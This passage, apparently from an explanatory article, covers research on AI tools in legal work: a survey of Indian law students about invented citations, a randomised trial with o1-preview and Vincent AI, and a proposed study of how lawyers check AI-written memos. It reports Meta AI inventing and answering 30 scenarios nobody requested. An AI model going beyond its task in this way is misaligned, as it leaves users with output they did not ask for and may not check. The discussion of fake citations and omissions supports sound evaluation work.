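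The instructions make these results harder to interpret. The researchers wanted a reliable system to flag uncertainty in the law, but they told each system to act as a senior judge and give a "definitive verdict". They acknowledge that this may have raised the systems' stated confidence. They scored each answer on whether its legal conclusion was right, and did not separately count relevant points it left out.

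They also describe "instructional over-compliance". After the last scenario, Meta AI invented 30 more and answered those too. This differs from accepting a false premise, since nobody had asked for the extra scenarios.

### What users catch

John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Of these, 160 had encountered invented citations several times, 140 occasionally and 80 never. Students who had encountered them several times rated how often they checked citations by hand at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Just over half of all the students said they verified AI output only "sometimes".

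The researchers suggest that students may begin checking after a bad experience, but note that a single survey can't establish this. Checking could also lead to the bad experiences, because a student who checks every citation will find more fakes. Some of the 80 students who said they had "never" met an invented citation may have handed one in without knowing, so the survey has a selection effect similar to the one in the court records. The survey also asked only about invented citations. A survey about omissions would face a worse problem, since students can't report gaps they didn't notice.

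In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, with the legal research product Vincent AI, or without AI. Productivity rose by about 34 to 140 per cent with o1-preview and by 38 to 115 per cent with Vincent AI, depending on the task. Work done with o1-preview contained some hallucinations, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI.

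The hallucinations in the finished work are the ones that students failed to remove. We can't calculate what share they caught without knowing how many the tools produced. The trial compared errors by looking at hallucinations. A missed issue could at most lower the mark for quality, which also reflected many other weaknesses. Better marks are some evidence against widespread omission, but we can't tell from them whether students added points that a tool had left out.

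Students may also check differently from practising lawyers, who have more experience but less time. John and colleagues recommend studying advocates and judges next. A useful trial would give lawyers four versions of the same memo: one sound, one with an invented case, one that cites a real case for something it doesn't hold, and one that lacks a controlling authority. Researchers would then know what each lawyer had to find, and the sound version would show which lawyers report faults that aren't there.

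Such a trial should also record how the lawyers check the tool's work. A lawyer who opens every citation in the tenant's memo will find the invented case and, if she reads carefully, the misused one. But she will not find the 10-day limit this way if the memo omits it. She would have to research the question herself, which would take much of the time the tool was supposed to save.
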